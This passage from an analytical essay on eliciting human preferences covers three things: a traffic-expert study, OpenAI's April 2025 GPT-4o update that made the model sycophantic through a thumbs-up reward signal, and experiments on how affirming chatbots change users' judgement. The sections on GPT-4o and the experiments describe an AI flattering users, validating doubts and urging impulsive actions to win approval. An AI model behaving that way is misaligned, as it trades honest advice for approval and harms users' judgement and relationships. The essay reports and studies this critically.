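Both experts preferred ranking and called the software useful. They chose the same setting with ranking but different ones with pairwise questions, so at least one of them must have chosen differently under the two methods. Zintgraf and colleagues count both the agreement and the experts' preference for ranking in its favour, but two people could easily agree by chance if the software steered both towards the same few options. An expert whose choice changed may have learned something from the first session, or may have had no settled preference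 among several good settings. A third session with both settings side by side might have shown which explanation was right.

The study measured how long the experts took, how many questions they answered and what they thought of the software. It had no independent measure of whether they chose well, and it did not examine how the chosen settings performed on the street.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

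OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

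Changes that seem harmless when tested separately can cause harm together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. In a weighted sum, the candid answer wins as long as the thumbs signal has less than about 29 per cent of the weight. Raising its share from 10 to 20 per cent does no visible harm, and neither does a second change of the same size tested separately. Together, the two changes raise the share to 30 per cent, and training begins to favour flattery.

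OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users who choose to click thumbs-up are rating how an answer seems at the time, so their ratings can't reflect whether they later regret quitting a job or sending an angry message.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it shared the main weakness of the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers than to these impressions and released the update, which it later called the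 wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several personalities.

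Testing for sycophancy addresses the fault most directly, because it measures what user approval can hide. The other promises still rely on users' judgements. Long-term satisfaction should capture more regrets, but a chatbot can influence that too, as Carroll and colleagues' analysis of later preferences suggests. If users can choose a personality, many may choose a flattering one.

### Experiments on flattering answers

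Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that affirmed the user's actions or one that did not. People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

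The effect on judgement was larger in a second experiment, where people imagined themselves in a dispute that an online community had judged to be their fault. In the published paper, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added another version of the experiment in which some participants believed a person had written the reply. This belief made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

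Each participant in these experiments saw only one kind of answer, so none of them chose flattery over an alternative. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instead had 500 people talk to an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels, and then pick one to continue with. Participants picked the affirming chatbot 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it mostly said that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Which chatbot people want to keep talking to and which gives better advice are evidently different questions, so a developer who wants good advice should not train on answers to the first.

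Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, including a group that used no chatbot. People who used the affirming chatbot consistently rated it more helpful than others rated the neutral one. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with them. The higher ratings they gave after every session did not reflect this lower satisfaction.

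Users may dislike coldness more than they want flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated their satisfaction with a deliberately objective chatbot at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for an ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot's ratings did not differ significantly from those of two sycophantic versions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and reports that some of these are associated with lower trust and others with higher trust. A developer may therefore be able to remove the unearned agreement and keep the warmth that people like, but a thumbs-up doesn't show which of the two the user liked.

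*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how participants saw a sycophantic chatbot without changing its effect on them. If this finding holds up, warning people is not enough, because a user could know that the chatbot flatters and still come away with a distorted judgement, which would affect the feedback they gave next.

### Comparisons, checks and optimisation

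| | Heart transplants | Amsterdam | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Yearly results of hypothetical policies | Simulated results of achievable settings | Single answers, as they read them |
| Who judged | 26 volunteers from academic communities | Two traffic experts | Users who clicked a button |
| Effort | About 40 comparisons | Two to six minutes per method | One click |
| Check on the answers | Ten more questions of the same kind | A second method, though not intended as a check | A trial that used similar feedback |
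| Use of the answers | To train a policy, in simulation | To pick one of 75 settings | To train a model for the public |

The factor in the last row affects how much harm a mistaken preference can do. An Amsterdam expert who answered carelessly would still have ended up with one of 75 efficient settings, after seeing its results. Training a policy on average weights is riskier because it can lead to a combination of results that no participant has seen. Reinforcement learning went furthest beyond what people had reviewed, producing new answers for a service with 500 million weekly users and favouring whatever earned approval, including qualities nobody had meant to reward. Yet the GPT-4o feedback took the least thought to give, and the trial meant to check it had the same bias.

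The heart study's success should not be credited to its slow, careful elicitation. Nobody has used its policy to allocate a heart, so it could not have failed as GPT-4o did. Its gains also rest on predictions of how long each patient would live with or without a particular heart. A policy that selects patients with the highest predicted benefit will tend to favour those whose benefit the model overestimates, so some of the extra years of life may not be real.

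Three cases also can't show how often elicitation goes wrong. The GPT-4o fault came to light because it was obvious within days. A milder version might have raised satisfaction scores and stayed in place. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature, such as how long people took. OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update, and its two accounts don't report a test of the same update without the thumbs signal. Training both versions and randomly assigning users to them would have shown how much of the flattery came from that signal, provided that OpenAI measured flattery directly instead of asking users which version they liked.
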